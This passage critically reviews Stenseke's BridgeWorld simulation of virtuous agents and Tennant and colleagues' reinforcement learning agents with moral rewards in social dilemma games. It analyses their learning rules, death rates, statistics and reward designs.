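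Honesty isn't a mean in BridgeWorld either, because telling the truth never harms anyone there, so an agent can't be too truthful. Stenseke acknowledges that placing honesty between deceitfulness and truthfulness is unconventional, since Aristotle placed truthfulness between boasting and understatement.

### Six parts on paper, three numbers in the program

Stenseke presents BridgeWorld's agents as a version of a general model with six connected parts. The version he ran is far simpler.

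| Part of the general model | Its job | What BridgeWorld uses |
|---|---|---|
| Input network | Recognises which virtue a situation calls for | A fixed link from each kind of request to one virtue |
| Virtue networks | Choose an action | One number per virtue, compared with a threshold |
| Action output | Carries out the action | Two possible answers to each request |
| Outcome network | Works out what the action achieved | Results that the program already knows |
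| Eudaimonic reward system | Turns the result into a change in e-value | A fixed list of rewarded and punished answers |
| Phronetic learning system | Adjusts the virtue | A step of 0.1 up or down |

None of the networks in BridgeWorld's agents learns to recognise anything. In the 2021 paper, Stenseke counted understanding a situation and understanding an outcome among the main elements of practical wisdom, and suggested training separate networks on labelled examples for each. BridgeWorld's agents need neither ability, because an encounter with a drowning agent is always a matter of courage, and they never have to judge whether a rescue was foolish or a gift unwise.

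The fixed links also remove conflicts between virtues, because each request in BridgeWorld involves only one virtue. In other situations, honesty may require telling a painful truth that a compassionate person might keep quiet about. The 2021 paper suggests several ways to settle such conflicts, such as letting the stronger virtue win or ranking the virtues in advance, but Stenseke admits that he left the problem aside.

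BridgeWorld also simplifies the mathematics. The general model has the usual goal of reinforcement learning, which is to maximize the expected total of discounted rewards. The formula for BridgeWorld drops the discount factor, and the learning rule responds only to the latest answer. An agent therefore could not learn to help now for a later benefit, even if such a benefit existed.

### What the agents learn from

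The e-type determines which answers count as success. An agent with the selfish e-type gains e-value when it ignores a drowning agent or a beggar, and loses it when it helps. Giving directions doesn't change its e-value, because neither telling the truth nor lying affects the speaker, so its honesty can change only through copying or from one generation to the next. Stenseke included this type for comparison and calls it "a rather inappropriate conception of eudaimonia".

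An agent with the praise/blame e-type gains e-value when other agents praise it and loses e-value when they blame it. They praise it for telling the truth, rescuing and sharing, and blame it for lying, ignoring and refusing. Stenseke chose this type because people use praise and blame to hold each other responsible and to enforce norms of cooperation. Agents praise a rescue whether the water is violent or calm, so this reward does not keep courage at its best value.

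Learning takes place each time an agent answers a request. The program checks whether the answer raised or lowered the agent's e-value and then moves the relevant virtue by 0.1. According to Stenseke, a rise in e-value makes a positive virtue more positive and a negative virtue more negative, and a fall does the opposite. As a formula:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (sign of the old value) × (sign of the change in e-value)

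For example, a selfish agent with a generosity of +0.25 gives to three beggars in turn and loses e-value each time, so its generosity falls to 0.15, then 0.05, then −0.05. It refuses the fourth beggar and gains e-value, which moves its generosity to −0.15. Each further refusal strengthens the habit until generosity reaches −1, as the rule's designer intended.

The same rule also fails for courage. Suppose a selfish agent has a courage of +0.3 and hears a call for help at a stream level of +0.6. Because 0.3 is less than 0.6, the agent ignores the call, and its e-value rises. Its courage is positive, so this reward raises it to 0.4. The reward for refusing has made the agent more willing to attempt a rescue next time.

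| Courage before | Stream level | Answer | Courage afterwards, selfish e-type | Courage afterwards, praise/blame e-type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | +0.6 | Ignores | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| +0.3 | −0.2 | Attempts rescue | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| −0.3 | +0.6 | Ignores | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| −0.3 | −0.7 | Attempts rescue | −0.2 | −0.4 |

Both rescue cases assume that the rescuer survives. A timid agent that is praised for a rescue becomes more timid, and a brave one that is blamed for a refusal becomes less brave. This problem arises because the formula uses the sign of the virtue as a stand-in for what the agent did. The sign and the act always agree for honesty and generosity, but for courage they differ whenever a brave agent declines a dangerous rescue or a timid one attempts an easy rescue.

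This happens in (1 − |*c*|)/2 of calls, or 35 per cent at a courage of 0.3. Most updates are still correct, so courage drifts in the intended direction by an average of 0.1 × |*c*| per call. Selfish agents still tend towards cowardice and praise-seekers towards recklessness. But the drift almost disappears near zero, where changes in courage are mostly due to chance.

Stenseke's program may not have this fault. In his discussion, he summarises the courage rule as saving an agent whenever courage is above zero, and the formula would work with that threshold. The printed learning rule may come from a simpler version of the model. Someone rebuilding BridgeWorld could avoid the problem by tying the update to the act, so that rewards for rescuing raise courage and rewards for refusing lower it.

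### Exemplars, death and rebirth

In some runs, agents also learn by copying each other. At the end of each day, the program pairs each agent with another at random. If the two have the same e-type and the partner has the higher e-value, the first agent copies all three of the partner's virtue values. Every population in the experiments had a single e-type, so copying depended only on the e-values.

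Copying changes an agent's character far more than practice does. In a random pair, each agent has about an even chance of having the lower e-value, so roughly half the population may replace its whole character in a single day. Learning from an answer moves one virtue by only 0.1. E-value also favours older agents because it starts at zero and accumulates. An agent that has collected rewards for thirty days will usually outrank one that has behaved the same way for five. Some agents also become exemplars through luck on the bridges.

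When an agent dies, the program replaces it. In 95 per cent of cases the newborn receives the average of two randomly chosen agents' virtue values. Parents with courage of +0.8 and −0.6, for example, have a child with courage of +0.1. In the remaining 5 per cent the newborn is a mutant with random values. An agent's virtue values include whatever it has learned, so its children, unlike biological children, inherit the results of its experience.

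This inheritance matters because agents live short lives. They each fall into the water once every ten days on average, so they have little time to form a character from scratch. Repeated averaging also makes the agents' traits more alike, while mutants keep adding extreme values. Dead agents presumably can't become parents, so traits that kill their owners become rarer even though the program doesn't pick parents for their success. This selection happens even in the comparison runs, where Stenseke switched off learning.

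### Where the published rules run out

A programmer could use the article to build a world like BridgeWorld, but couldn't be sure it matched the original, because the article leaves some details unspecified. Several of these details can affect the results. Stenseke offers the software and data on request.

The largest gap in the description concerns the e-types. In the typeset article, Stenseke says there are three but describes only two, the selfish and praise/blame types. The third, a selfish/selfless hybrid, appears only in the results, where it has the lowest death rates. In the 2021 paper, Stenseke defined selfish and selfless e-types separately but did not explain how to combine them. The hybrid may reward helping when the risk is low or the agent has food to spare, and refusing otherwise. Two details support this guess. The learning function takes the size of an event, such as the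 stream level, as an input, although the step is always 0.1 and neither of the described e-types needs it. Stenseke also attributes the selfish agents' poor results to their refusal to help regardless of risk or surplus, which suggests that other agents take these into account. The hybrid could also reasonably be read as a simple sum of both agents' gains, which would produce different rewards.

The begging formula contradicts its own explanation. An agent begs when its "beg factor" exceeds 0.2, where

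beg factor = (1 − reserve/10) × (generosity + 1)/2

In the printed formula, the second part of the beg factor rises with generosity, although Stenseke describes it as selfishness and writes that hungrier and more selfish agents are more likely to beg. With a reserve of 5, an agent with generosity +0.6 has a beg factor of 0.40 and begs, while one with generosity −0.6 has a factor of 0.10 and doesn't. An agent with generosity of −0.6 or less never begs, even when it has no food.

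Replacing "generosity + 1" with "1 − generosity" would make the formula match the explanation and the rule for directions, under which agents with generosity of 0.5 or more are too selfless to ask. The choice makes little difference in a completely selfish population, since nobody gives. In a completely selfless population, everyone begs when hungry and everyone gives under the printed formula, but nobody begs under the corrected one, so no food changes hands.

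Stenseke also reverses the rule for gifts at one point, so that the giver's reserve rises and the beggar's falls. In both his description of the world and the payoff matrix, the food goes to the beggar, so this slip is easy to correct.

Smaller gaps remain:

- Liars may lie without knowing where the food is. The program must either supply them with an island that is certainly wrong or let some of their lies turn out true by accident.
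- Virtues stay between −1 and +1, but the article has no rule for a step that would take a value past the end.
- A donor may meet several beggars on the same evening, with no stated limit on what it gives away.
- Agents that have fallen into the water crossed the same bridge as everyone else, so a literal program would also ask them to rescue one another.

### In what sense this is a commons

Unlike Hardin's pasture, BridgeWorld's food supply is not depleted by use. Any number of agents can visit the food island on the same day, and each collects 1.25 units. The food moves after four days, however many agents have fed there. The supply therefore lacks the rivalry that Apesteguia and Maier-Rigaud consider fundamental, and an agent cannot take more or less than its share.

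Unlimited food also means that an agent loses nothing by revealing the food island, whereas a herdsman who tells others about good grass must then share it. Since lying doesn't benefit the liar, choosing whether to lie is not a social dilemma. Choosing whether to give food is a social dilemma only in some cases. A gift moves energy between agents without creating any, so it helps the group when a well-fed agent keeps a starving one alive, but achieves nothing when the donor starves in the beggar's place.

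If agents either refuse every call for rescue or attempt a rescue whenever the stream level is below zero, and the chance of falling is 0.1, each agent has the following daily risk of drowning under the rules. The figure for a lone helper assumes about 25 agents on its bridge.

| What the agent does | What the others do | Daily risk of drowning |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Help | 6.25% |
| Helps | Help | 7.5% |
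| Refuses | Refuse | 10% |
| Helps | Refuse | About 34% |

An agent is safer refusing to help whatever the others do, but every agent is safer when all help than when all refuse. The pattern matches the ten-user game, with the risk of death in place of points. In a population of 100, universal refusal causes about 2.5 deaths a day.

Stenseke bases his use of the word "tragedy" on this kind of accumulated harm. The agents share the chance that somebody on the bridge will help, so the rescue problem is more like a public good, which depends on agents contributing, than a shared pasture, which depends on them limiting their use.

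Agents cannot stop free riders from enjoying this good. BridgeWorld's agents remember where the food is but not who helped whom, so a bystander treats a hero and a habitual coward alike. Stenseke writes that a prosperous population needs "some way of suppressing exploiters", but the agents can neither recognise nor avoid them. Danielson's players, by contrast, could test a partner before cooperating. Blame is the only sanction on the islands, and it affects only agents whose e-type gives it weight. Good conduct earns no favours in return, so whether agents keep helping depends on the reward the designer chose and on which agents live long enough to pass on their traits.

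## BridgeWorld: what the runs found and why

Stenseke compared seven populations. In one, the agents neither learned nor had an e-type, so their virtues changed only through death, inheritance and mutation. The other six used the selfish, praise/blame and selfish/selfless e-types, each with and without copying from exemplars. He ran each population ten times, for 1,000 days per run. The first two columns of figures below are his, and the other two follow from the scale explained in the next paragraphs.

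| Population | Mean death rate | Standard deviation | Deaths per day | Average life in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 2.452 | 0.508 | 12.3 | 8.2 |
| Selfish | 3.037 | 0.257 | 15.2 | 6.6 |
| Selfish, with exemplars | 4.076 | 0.913 | 20.4 | 4.9 |
| Praise/blame | 2.218 | 0.042 | 11.1 | 9.0 |
| Praise/blame, with exemplars | 2.286 | 0.075 | 11.4 | 8.7 |
| Selfish/selfless | 1.843 | 0.033 | 9.2 | 10.9 |
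| Selfish/selfless, with exemplars | 1.803 | 0.026 | 9.0 | 11.1 |

The hybrid populations lost the fewest agents and the selfish ones the most. Populations that learned from praise and blame did about as well as those that did not learn, which Stenseke had not quite expected.

### What the death rate counts

The published death rates have to be multiplied by 5 to give deaths per day. The caption to Stenseke's graphs defines the death rate as the total number of deaths so far, divided by the number of days and then by 5, a factor he added only to make the curves easier to compare. The caption to his table of results doesn't mention the 5, but the figures make sense only if it applies there too. About ten of the hundred agents fall into the water each day, and selfish agents learn to leave them there, so a selfish population should lose about ten agents a day to drowning alone, yet its published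 rate is about 3. Multiplying by 5 gives 15.2 deaths a day, enough to account for about ten drownings and five starvations.

The correction lowers the estimated average lifespan in the best population from 55 days to about eleven. Because a newborn replaces every agent that dies, a population of 100 that loses ten agents a day has an average lifespan of ten days.

The rate is also a running average over the whole run, so the final figure for a population that needed 200 days to settle includes those days. The table therefore does not show how well each population was doing at the end.

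### Which differences are clear

With ten runs per population, the standard error of the gap between two means is √((SD₁² + SD₂²)/10). A gap smaller than about 2.2 standard errors could easily be due to chance.

| Higher rate | Lower rate | Gap in deaths per day | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise/blame | Selfish/selfless | 1.9 | 22 |
| Selfish | Praise/blame | 4.1 | 9.9 |
| No learning | Selfish/selfless | 3.0 | 3.8 |
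| Selfish, with exemplars | Selfish | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| Selfish | No learning | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Selfish/selfless | Selfish/selfless, with exemplars | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Praise/blame, with exemplars | Praise/blame | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| No learning | Praise/blame | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The ranking of the three e-types is secure. Stenseke writes that praise and blame did "only" marginally better than no learning, but ten runs are too few to establish even that, since chance alone would produce a gap the size of the one in the last row almost one time in five. The populations without learning also varied twelve times as much from run to run as the praise/blame populations. If the results without learning were spread fairly evenly around their mean, about a third of those populations did better than the average praise/blame population.

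Exemplars have a fairly reliable effect on the hybrid, but it hardly matters because it saves only one life every five days. Their effect on praise and blame is similarly small and less certain, because the table contains eight comparisons and one of them may well look impressive by chance.

### Why moderate courage saves the most lives

Stenseke does not calculate the best level of courage, but his rules determine it. Suppose that everyone on a bridge has courage *c*, that at least one of them is there to answer a call for help, and that all stream levels and rescue draws are equally likely. Rescue attempts then save an average of (1 − *c*²)/4 lives per fall, compared with one certain death when nobody tries. Expected deaths per fall are therefore

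1 − (1 − *c*²)/4 = (3 + *c*²)/4

The expected number of deaths per fall is 0.75 at *c* = 0 and 1 at either extreme. With ten falls a day, a population with perfectly moderate courage loses 7.5 agents a day on average, and one made up entirely of cowards or entirely of daredevils loses 10. The moderate agents already follow the best rescue policy, which is to attempt a rescue when the stream level is below zero and refuse when it is above zero, so no other policy can bring the average below 7.5.

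The best courage would move away from zero if a failed attempt did not always kill both agents. Suppose a failed rescuer swam ashore half the time. At stream level *s*, an attempt would then save (1 − *s*)/2 lives on average and lose (1 + *s*)/4. These are equal at *s* = 1/3, so the best courage would be +0.33. If instead violent currents became more common and nothing else changed, the best courage would still be zero, although more agents would drown.

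If a population settled near zero, that would show that the population had learned the optimum the programmer set there. The programmer could have set the optimum almost anywhere on the scale, so the result would not be evidence that courage is a mean between two vices.

### Hunger accounts for most of the differences

Between 7.5 and 10 agents drown each day whatever the population's courage. Subtracting those limits from the total deaths gives a range for starvation.

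| Population | Starved per day |
|---|---|
| No learning | 2.3 to 4.8 |
| Selfish | 5.2 to 7.7 |
| Selfish, with exemplars | 10.4 to 12.9 |
| Praise/blame | 1.1 to 3.6 |
| Praise/blame, with exemplars | 1.4 to 3.9 |
| Selfish/selfless | 0 to 1.7 |
| Selfish/selfless, with exemplars | 0 to 1.5 |

The selfish population loses six more agents a day than the hybrid population. Courage can explain at most 2.5 of those deaths, so at least 3.5 are due to hunger. Stenseke attributes the selfish agents' death rate to their refusal to rescue others or share food. The refusal to share is unlikely to account for so much starvation, because a gift only moves food from one agent to another. The amount of food the population collects depends on how many agents know where it is, which depends on honesty.

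The selfish reward gives agents no incentive to tell the truth, so a selfish population can contain any mixture of truthful and lying agents, whereas praise rewards every correct answer about the food. This difference would explain why the praise/blame agents starve so much less than the selfish ones, though they may drown as often.

The standard deviations fit the same explanation. Random falls alone would make the published rates differ by about 0.02 from run to run, and the two hybrid populations vary only slightly more than that. The selfish populations and the one without learning vary most (0.257, 0.913 and 0.508), and nothing in them rewards honesty. If honesty drifts, one run may end up with mostly truthful agents and another with mostly liars. This remains an inference, because Stenseke does not discuss honesty in his explanation of the results and the hybrid's reward is unknown.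 A rerun with honesty fixed at the same value in every population would test it.

### Why praise led to reckless sacrifice

Stenseke attributes the mediocre result for praise and blame partly to the recklessness and selflessness they promote in a ruthless environment. The reward for a rescue does not depend on the danger. At a stream level of +0.9, a rescue succeeds one time in twenty, and an attempt leaves the group with 0.9 fewer lives on average. Yet a rescuer that survives gets the same praise as for pulling someone out of calm water, and an agent that sensibly stays on the bridge gets blamed. Agents that drown attempting a rescue learn nothing from it. The reward for generosity has the same flaw, since others praise an agent for giving away its last meal even if it starves that evening.

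If praise drives courage to +1, ten agents drown each day, as many as when nobody helps. The rough breakdown of deaths below assumes this happens. For the population without learning, it uses the average courage of −0.45 that Stenseke gives for one run.

| Population | Drowned per day | Starved per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise/blame | 10.0 | 1.1 | 11.1 |
| No learning | 8.0 | 4.3 | 12.3 |

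On these figures, the two populations nearly tie because two large differences run in opposite directions. With praise, about three fewer agents starve each day, but two more drown. Praise works well for teaching honesty, which has no harmful excess on the islands, but poorly for teaching courage, which can be harmful in excess.

Praise might work better if it depended on the stream level. Agents could praise rescues at levels below zero and blame those above, which would tend to keep courage near the middle. But whoever gives the praise must already know where the danger outweighs the benefit. The learner could then manage with very little practical wisdom, because the rule for praising would contain it.

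The hybrid may work in a similar way. Even if nobody starved, its total of 9.2 deaths a day means that (3 + *c*²)/4 cannot be more than 0.92 per fall, so a population with uniform courage must have stayed between about −0.83 and +0.83. The hybrid therefore avoided both extremes. How it did so depends on its unspecified reward. If the reward already favours helping only when the risk is low, the agents' success shows that they can learn a sensible rule when the designer scores them by it. If the reward adds up both agents' gains and losses, the agents worked out more of the rule themselves.

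### What copying an exemplar spreads

In a selfish population, the exemplar an agent copies has usually lived longer and refused more requests than the agent has. Within days, copying therefore spreads the character of the agents that have refused the most requests. Stenseke found that copying raised the death rate by a third.

More cowardice cannot account for most of the extra deaths. Drowning can take at most ten agents a day on average, and copying added 5.2 deaths a day to the existing 15.2. At least 2.7 of the additional deaths must be from starvation, and almost all of them were if the selfish agents were already refusing nearly every rescue.

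The way agents copy honesty may be part of the explanation. An agent copies its exemplar's level of honesty along with its courage and generosity, although honesty contributed nothing to the exemplar's score. Biologists call it hitchhiking when a neutral trait spreads because its carriers also have a favoured one. If a few successful refusers happen to be liars, they can turn the population into liars, and agents that don't find the food by luck then have nobody to direct them to it. A few truthful refusers could also spread honesty, so hitchhiking explains the wide variation between runs better than it explains the high average.

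The selfish result with exemplars also does not fit the published rules. Even an agent that never finds food lives until its sixth day unless it drowns first. With a 10 per cent daily risk of drowning, such agents live about 4.7 days on average, so a population of 100 could lose at most about 21.3 a day, or 4.27 on the published scale. If ten results average 4.076 and none exceeds 4.27, their standard deviation cannot be above about 0.61. Stenseke reports 0.913, so at least one run must have exceeded 4.27.

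The limit assumes that newborns start with 5 units of food and that agents keep their food, as the selfish ones learn to do. Perhaps newborns start with less, or the program differs from the description in some other way. Anyone who rebuilds BridgeWorld should check this condition first. The finding that copying harms selfish agents may well hold, but the size of the harm depends on a detail the article doesn't give.

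For the other two e-types, copying made little difference to the number of deaths. Stenseke observed that it seemed to stabilise the virtues of the hybrid agents, while those of the praise/blame agents fluctuated more. The quality of the exemplars depends on the score used to identify them. Copying helped slightly where the reward was well matched to survival and did great damage where it was not, so it does not protect against a designer's poor choice of e-type.

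### What selection did without learning

Stenseke included the population without learning as a baseline that captures only "genetic drift", meaning random changes in inherited traits. But he explains its results by selection, a non-random process in which the most self-sacrificing agents die sooner and leave fewer offspring. In the run he graphed, average courage and generosity both started at about zero and had fallen to −0.45 and −0.28 after 1,000 days.

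Selection against courage weakens as courage falls. An agent with courage *c* runs its greatest risk at stream levels just below *c*, where a rescue fails with probability (1 + *c*)/2. These rescues kill the rescuer half the time at a courage of zero, 27.5 per cent of the time at −0.45, and hardly ever near −1. Being slightly bolder in a timid population therefore adds little risk of death. Mutants, which make up 5 per cent of newborns and have an average courage of zero, also keep pulling the population's average back towards zero.

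As a result, selection stopped at a level of courage that happens to suit the group quite well. If all agents had a courage of −0.45, about 8.0 would drown each day, half a death more than at the optimum. These agents had no reward, no exemplars and no way to learn from experience, yet they may have handled rescues better than the agents that received praise for rescuing.

This makes the population without learning a demanding baseline for courage but a weak one for honesty, because liars live as long as honest agents and so selection does not act directly on honesty. Selection also operates in all six learning populations, so their results do not show the effect of learning alone. In the praise/blame population, learning and selection have opposite effects, since praise makes agents bolder and the boldest agents die in the water.

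### What the runs did not test

All agents in a population had the same e-type. Stenseke warns that selfless agents in a mixed population "would be exploited by self-interested freeloaders", but he did not simulate one. His results for single-type societies do not show whether a society of helpers can last once free riders are born into it.

The rules suggest that it would struggle. If others help whenever the stream level is below zero, an agent that always refuses has a daily drowning risk of 6.25 per cent instead of 7.5. In the hybrid population, that difference would lengthen an average life from about eleven days to about twelve and a half, giving the agent more chances to become a parent. In the population without learning, heroes and cowards lived together at the start and the heroes became rarer, which hints at the same outcome. A proper test would need rules that BridgeWorld lacks,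 such as which e-type a child inherits when its parents have different ones.

Stenseke also suggests that future work use simpler games to look for "evolutionary stable virtues", and for stable forms of eudaimonia whose virtues may change over time. In evolutionary game theory, a strategy is stable if a few newcomers with a different strategy cannot spread through a population that uses it. By this test, a defender of virtue needs to show that a uniform population resists invasion, as well as that it has a low death rate.

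He also reports no results for other parameter values. The small difference between praise and no learning is especially sensitive to the chance of falling. Suppose courage and starvation stayed at the levels estimated above, but the bridges became more or less dangerous.

| Chance of falling | Praise/blame, deaths per day | No learning, deaths per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| 0.10 | 11.1 | 12.3 |
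| 0.20 | 21.1 | 20.3 |

Praise has a clear advantage on the safer bridges but does worse than no learning on the more dangerous ones. These figures are only rough, because courage and hunger would change with the danger, but they still show that a ranking obtained at one setting may not hold at another.

Finally, none of the seven populations contained agents designed directly to keep the group alive. Such an agent would need no virtues or learning. It could follow a few fixed rules, telling the truth, attempting a rescue when the stream level is below zero, and giving food only when it has some to spare. A population of these agents would lose 7.5 a day to the water, plus any that starved. The best hybrid population lost 9.0 a day, so the fixed rules could save at most 1.5 more. The hybrid agents therefore came close to the best possible result in BridgeWorld, but the fixed rules might have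 come just as close. Without that comparison, the runs cannot show that building agents out of virtues gave any advantage.

### Replications and later work

No independent replication or extension of BridgeWorld seems to have appeared by October 2026. Some references date the article to 2024, when the journal issue containing it came out, but they refer to the same experiments. The most closely related paper, *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*, came out in the same year as BridgeWorld and does not build on it. Its example is a learning agent that plays an immigration officer with a family to support, in a simplified role-playing game where accepting or rejecting bribes is a matter of honesty.

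The article became the third of seven papers in Stenseke's doctoral thesis at Lund, *How to build nice robots* (2025). He presents it there as a demonstration of the "promise" of artificial virtue ethics in a simulation, and adds no new runs in his summary. The thesis also contains the 2021 paper that proposed the design behind BridgeWorld. Most of the other papers cover different subjects, including how much computing time and memory ethical decisions require.

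Stenseke had also become less confident in the general approach. In another paper in the thesis, he argues that machines currently lack the capacities that would justify building them from a normative theory, and he recommends starting instead from the human practice in which a machine will work. BridgeWorld starts from a normative theory, and its agents do not work within any human practice.

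## Virtue as a reward: learning agents in repeated two-player dilemmas

BridgeWorld's agents store their virtues as trait values. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) put the virtue in the reward instead. Their agents start with no traits, and each learns by trial and error to earn a reward named after a moral theory. The researchers paired every type of agent with every other type in three standard games.

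### The games

In each game, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The figures are the points that one player receives.

| Game | Both cooperate | I cooperate, you defect | I defect, you cooperate | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The volunteer's dilemma is another name for Chicken, which Danielson also used. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can abandon the other and catch a hare alone.

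Tennant and colleagues separate two motives for defecting: greed, when the partner cooperates, and fear that the partner will defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting brings one extra point in both cases (4 − 3 and 2 − 1), so both motives are present. In the volunteer's dilemma, defecting gains a point against a cooperator but loses one against a defector, so only greed remains. The stag hunt reverses this gain and loss, so only fear remains.

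### How the agents learn

The agents use Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. An agent remembers what it and its partner did in the previous round, which gives four possible situations. For each situation it keeps one number for cooperating and one for defecting, eight in all. Each number, called a Q-value, estimates the total reward that will follow from that move, with later rewards discounted. After every round the agent corrects the number it has just used:

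new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the new situation − old Q)

The learning rate α is 0.01 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. All Q-values start at zero, so an agent that receives a reward of 4 in the first round raises the Q-value for its chosen action to 0.04. If it then earned 4 in every round, that Q-value would climb slowly towards 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40.

Both agents start by moving at random. The share of random moves falls steadily to zero over 10,000 rounds, and in the remaining moves each agent chooses the action with the higher Q-value. The researchers repeated each pairing 100 times and recorded what the two agents were doing at the end of each run.

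Memory and patience make cooperation possible even for a selfish agent. Against a partner that plays tit for tat, cooperating forever in the prisoner's dilemma is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 points, while defecting forever is worth 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22. But this requires a partner that answers the agent's moves in kind, which a partner still moving at random doesn't do.

### Six rewards

If *x* is the agent's own payoff and *y* its partner's, the rewards are as follows.

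- **Selfish:** *x*
- **Utilitarian:** *x* + *y*
- **Deontological:** −5 for defecting against a partner that cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise 0
- **Virtue-equality:** 1 − |*x* − *y*|/(*x* + *y*)
- **Virtue-kindness:** 5 for cooperating and 0 for defecting
- **Virtue-mixed:** half the equality reward, plus 0.5 for cooperating

The selfish agent is the only one that learns solely from its own payoff. A kind agent that loses points to a cheat every round doesn't learn from the loss, because its reward doesn't include points.

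When an agent defects in the prisoner's dilemma against a partner that cooperates and also cooperated in the previous round, the agent's payoff is 4 and the partner's is 1. A selfish agent receives a reward of 4, and a utilitarian agent receives 4 + 1 = 5. A deontological agent receives −5 for breaking its norm. The equality reward is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4, the kindness reward is 0, and the mixed reward is 0.2. The table gives the same calculation for every outcome, again with a partner that cooperated in the previous round.

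| Agent, partner | Selfish | Utilitarian | Deontological | Equality | Kindness | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, cooperates | 3 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Cooperates, defects | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Defects, cooperates | 4 | 5 | −5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Defects, defects | 2 | 4 | −5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The equality agent gets its full reward whenever it makes the same move as its partner, even if both defect. Two players with 2 points each are as equal as two with 3, so the agent has no reason to prefer the better outcome.

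The kindness agent gets 5 for cooperating whatever its partner does, so it faces no dilemma. The same is true of the utilitarian agent in all three games, since cooperating always raises the joint total. These agents only have to learn which of two moves earns more reward, and it would be surprising if they failed. The experiment is more informative about agents whose reward doesn't settle which move is better, and about how reliable cooperators fare with partners that defect.

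### Who cooperates and who gets exploited

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents fell into three groups. The utilitarian, deontological, kind and mixed agents behaved alike, so the table lists them together as "cooperators".

| Pairing | Outcome at the end of learning | Points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator and cooperator | Both cooperate in every run | 3 and 3 |
| Selfish and cooperator | The selfish agent exploits its partner in every run | 4 and 1 |
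| Selfish and selfish | Both defect in every run | 2 and 2 |
| Selfish and equality | Both defect in every run | 2 and 2 |
| Equality and equality | Both defect in half of the runs | 2 and 2 in those runs |
| Equality and cooperator | The equality agent exploits its partner in 15 to 20% of runs | 4 and 1 in those runs |

When one player defects against a cooperator, the pair earns 5 points in total, compared with 4 under mutual defection, but the lower individual score falls from 2 points to 1. Tennant and colleagues tracked the pair's total, the lower score and equality. Over 10,000 rounds, steady mutual cooperation would earn the pair 60,000 points. A cooperator facing a constant defector would earn 10,000, compared with 20,000 if it defected too. The pairs of cooperators did best on all three measures.

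The equality agents produced less equality than agents with other aims. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to slow learning, since the equality agents came to cooperate fully over longer runs. Against a partner that always cooperates, an equality agent can match its partner only by cooperating. The size of the reward may help explain why the agents did not learn to cooperate fully within 10,000 rounds. It differs by only 0.6 between a match and a mismatch, whereas the kindness reward differs by 5.

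Selfish agents behaved better in the other two games.

| Pairing | Volunteer's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish and selfish | Both cooperate in 21% of runs, both defect in at most 25% | Both defect in 36% |
| Selfish and equality | Both cooperate in 34% | Both cooperate in 45%, both defect in 42% |
| Selfish and cooperator | Both cooperate in over 40%, the selfish agent exploits in 56 to 57% | Both cooperate in over 55%, the selfish agent exploits in up to 43% |
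| Equality and equality | Both defect in 40% | Both defect in 48% |

Tennant and colleagues attribute the improvement to the payoffs, which remove fear from the volunteer's dilemma and greed from the stag hunt. The payoffs can't be the whole explanation. In the volunteer's dilemma, a selfish agent facing a reliable cooperator gets 5 by defecting and 4 by cooperating, so it should exploit its partner in every run, but it did so in little more than half. In the stag hunt, it should never exploit such a partner, because defecting earns it one point less than cooperating, but it did so in up to 43 per cent of runs.

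These near-even splits suggest that early luck decided the outcome. Against a partner that moves at random, cooperating and defecting both average 3 points in each of these games, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma defecting averages 3 and cooperating only 2. Q-values start at zero, far below their eventual levels, so the move an agent happens to make more often at first can gain a higher value simply because it is updated more often, and the agent then keeps choosing it. If this is right, some of the selfish agents' cooperation in the volunteer's dilemma would disappear with longer training, and so would their unprofitable betrayals in the stag hunt.

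### Two details of the moral agents

Selfish agents exploited the deontological agent in every run of the prisoner's dilemma, even though its norm is conditional cooperation. The norm does not require the agent to cooperate with a defector, but when its partner defected last time, the agent receives 0 whether it cooperates or defects. Later rewards cannot break the tie because the best available Q-value is 0 in every situation, so both moves keep the same value for the whole run.

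If the program broke such ties at random, this agent would defect against a defector half the time. The agent always cooperated, so the code presumably breaks ties in some fixed way, such as taking the first move on its list. The deontological agent's failure to defend itself would then result from a programming convention, and an agent with the same norm but a different convention might defend itself.

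The mixed agent was meant to reflect that a virtuous person has more than one virtue. It behaved just like the kind agent, and selfish partners exploited it just as often. This follows from its reward formula, where β is the weight on equality and 1 − β is the weight on kindness. When the partner defects in the prisoner's dilemma, the agent receives 0.4β + (1 − β) for cooperating and β for defecting, so defecting gives a higher reward only when β exceeds 0.625. The main runs used 0.5. When Tennant and colleagues tried other weights, they found more defensive behaviour only where equality had a much larger weight than kindness.

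A person with practical wisdom would weigh fairness against kindness differently depending on the other party. The mixed agent applies one fixed weighting to everyone, so it is a compromise between the two rewards that happens to favor kindness.

### Mixed populations that choose their partners

Pairs of agents can't avoid each other. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, put 16 agents in one population and let them choose whom to play. They kept the selfish agent and four of the moral ones, leaving out the mixed type, and added four opposites:

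- The anti-utilitarian agent tries to make the joint payoff as small as possible.
- The malicious deontological agent gets 5 for defecting against a partner that cooperated in its previous round.
- The virtue-inequality agent gets more the further apart the two payoffs are.
- The virtue-aggression agent gets 5 for every defection.

The last two names may puzzle readers of Aristotle, because Tennant and colleagues count a reward as a virtue if it represents any internal value of the agent.

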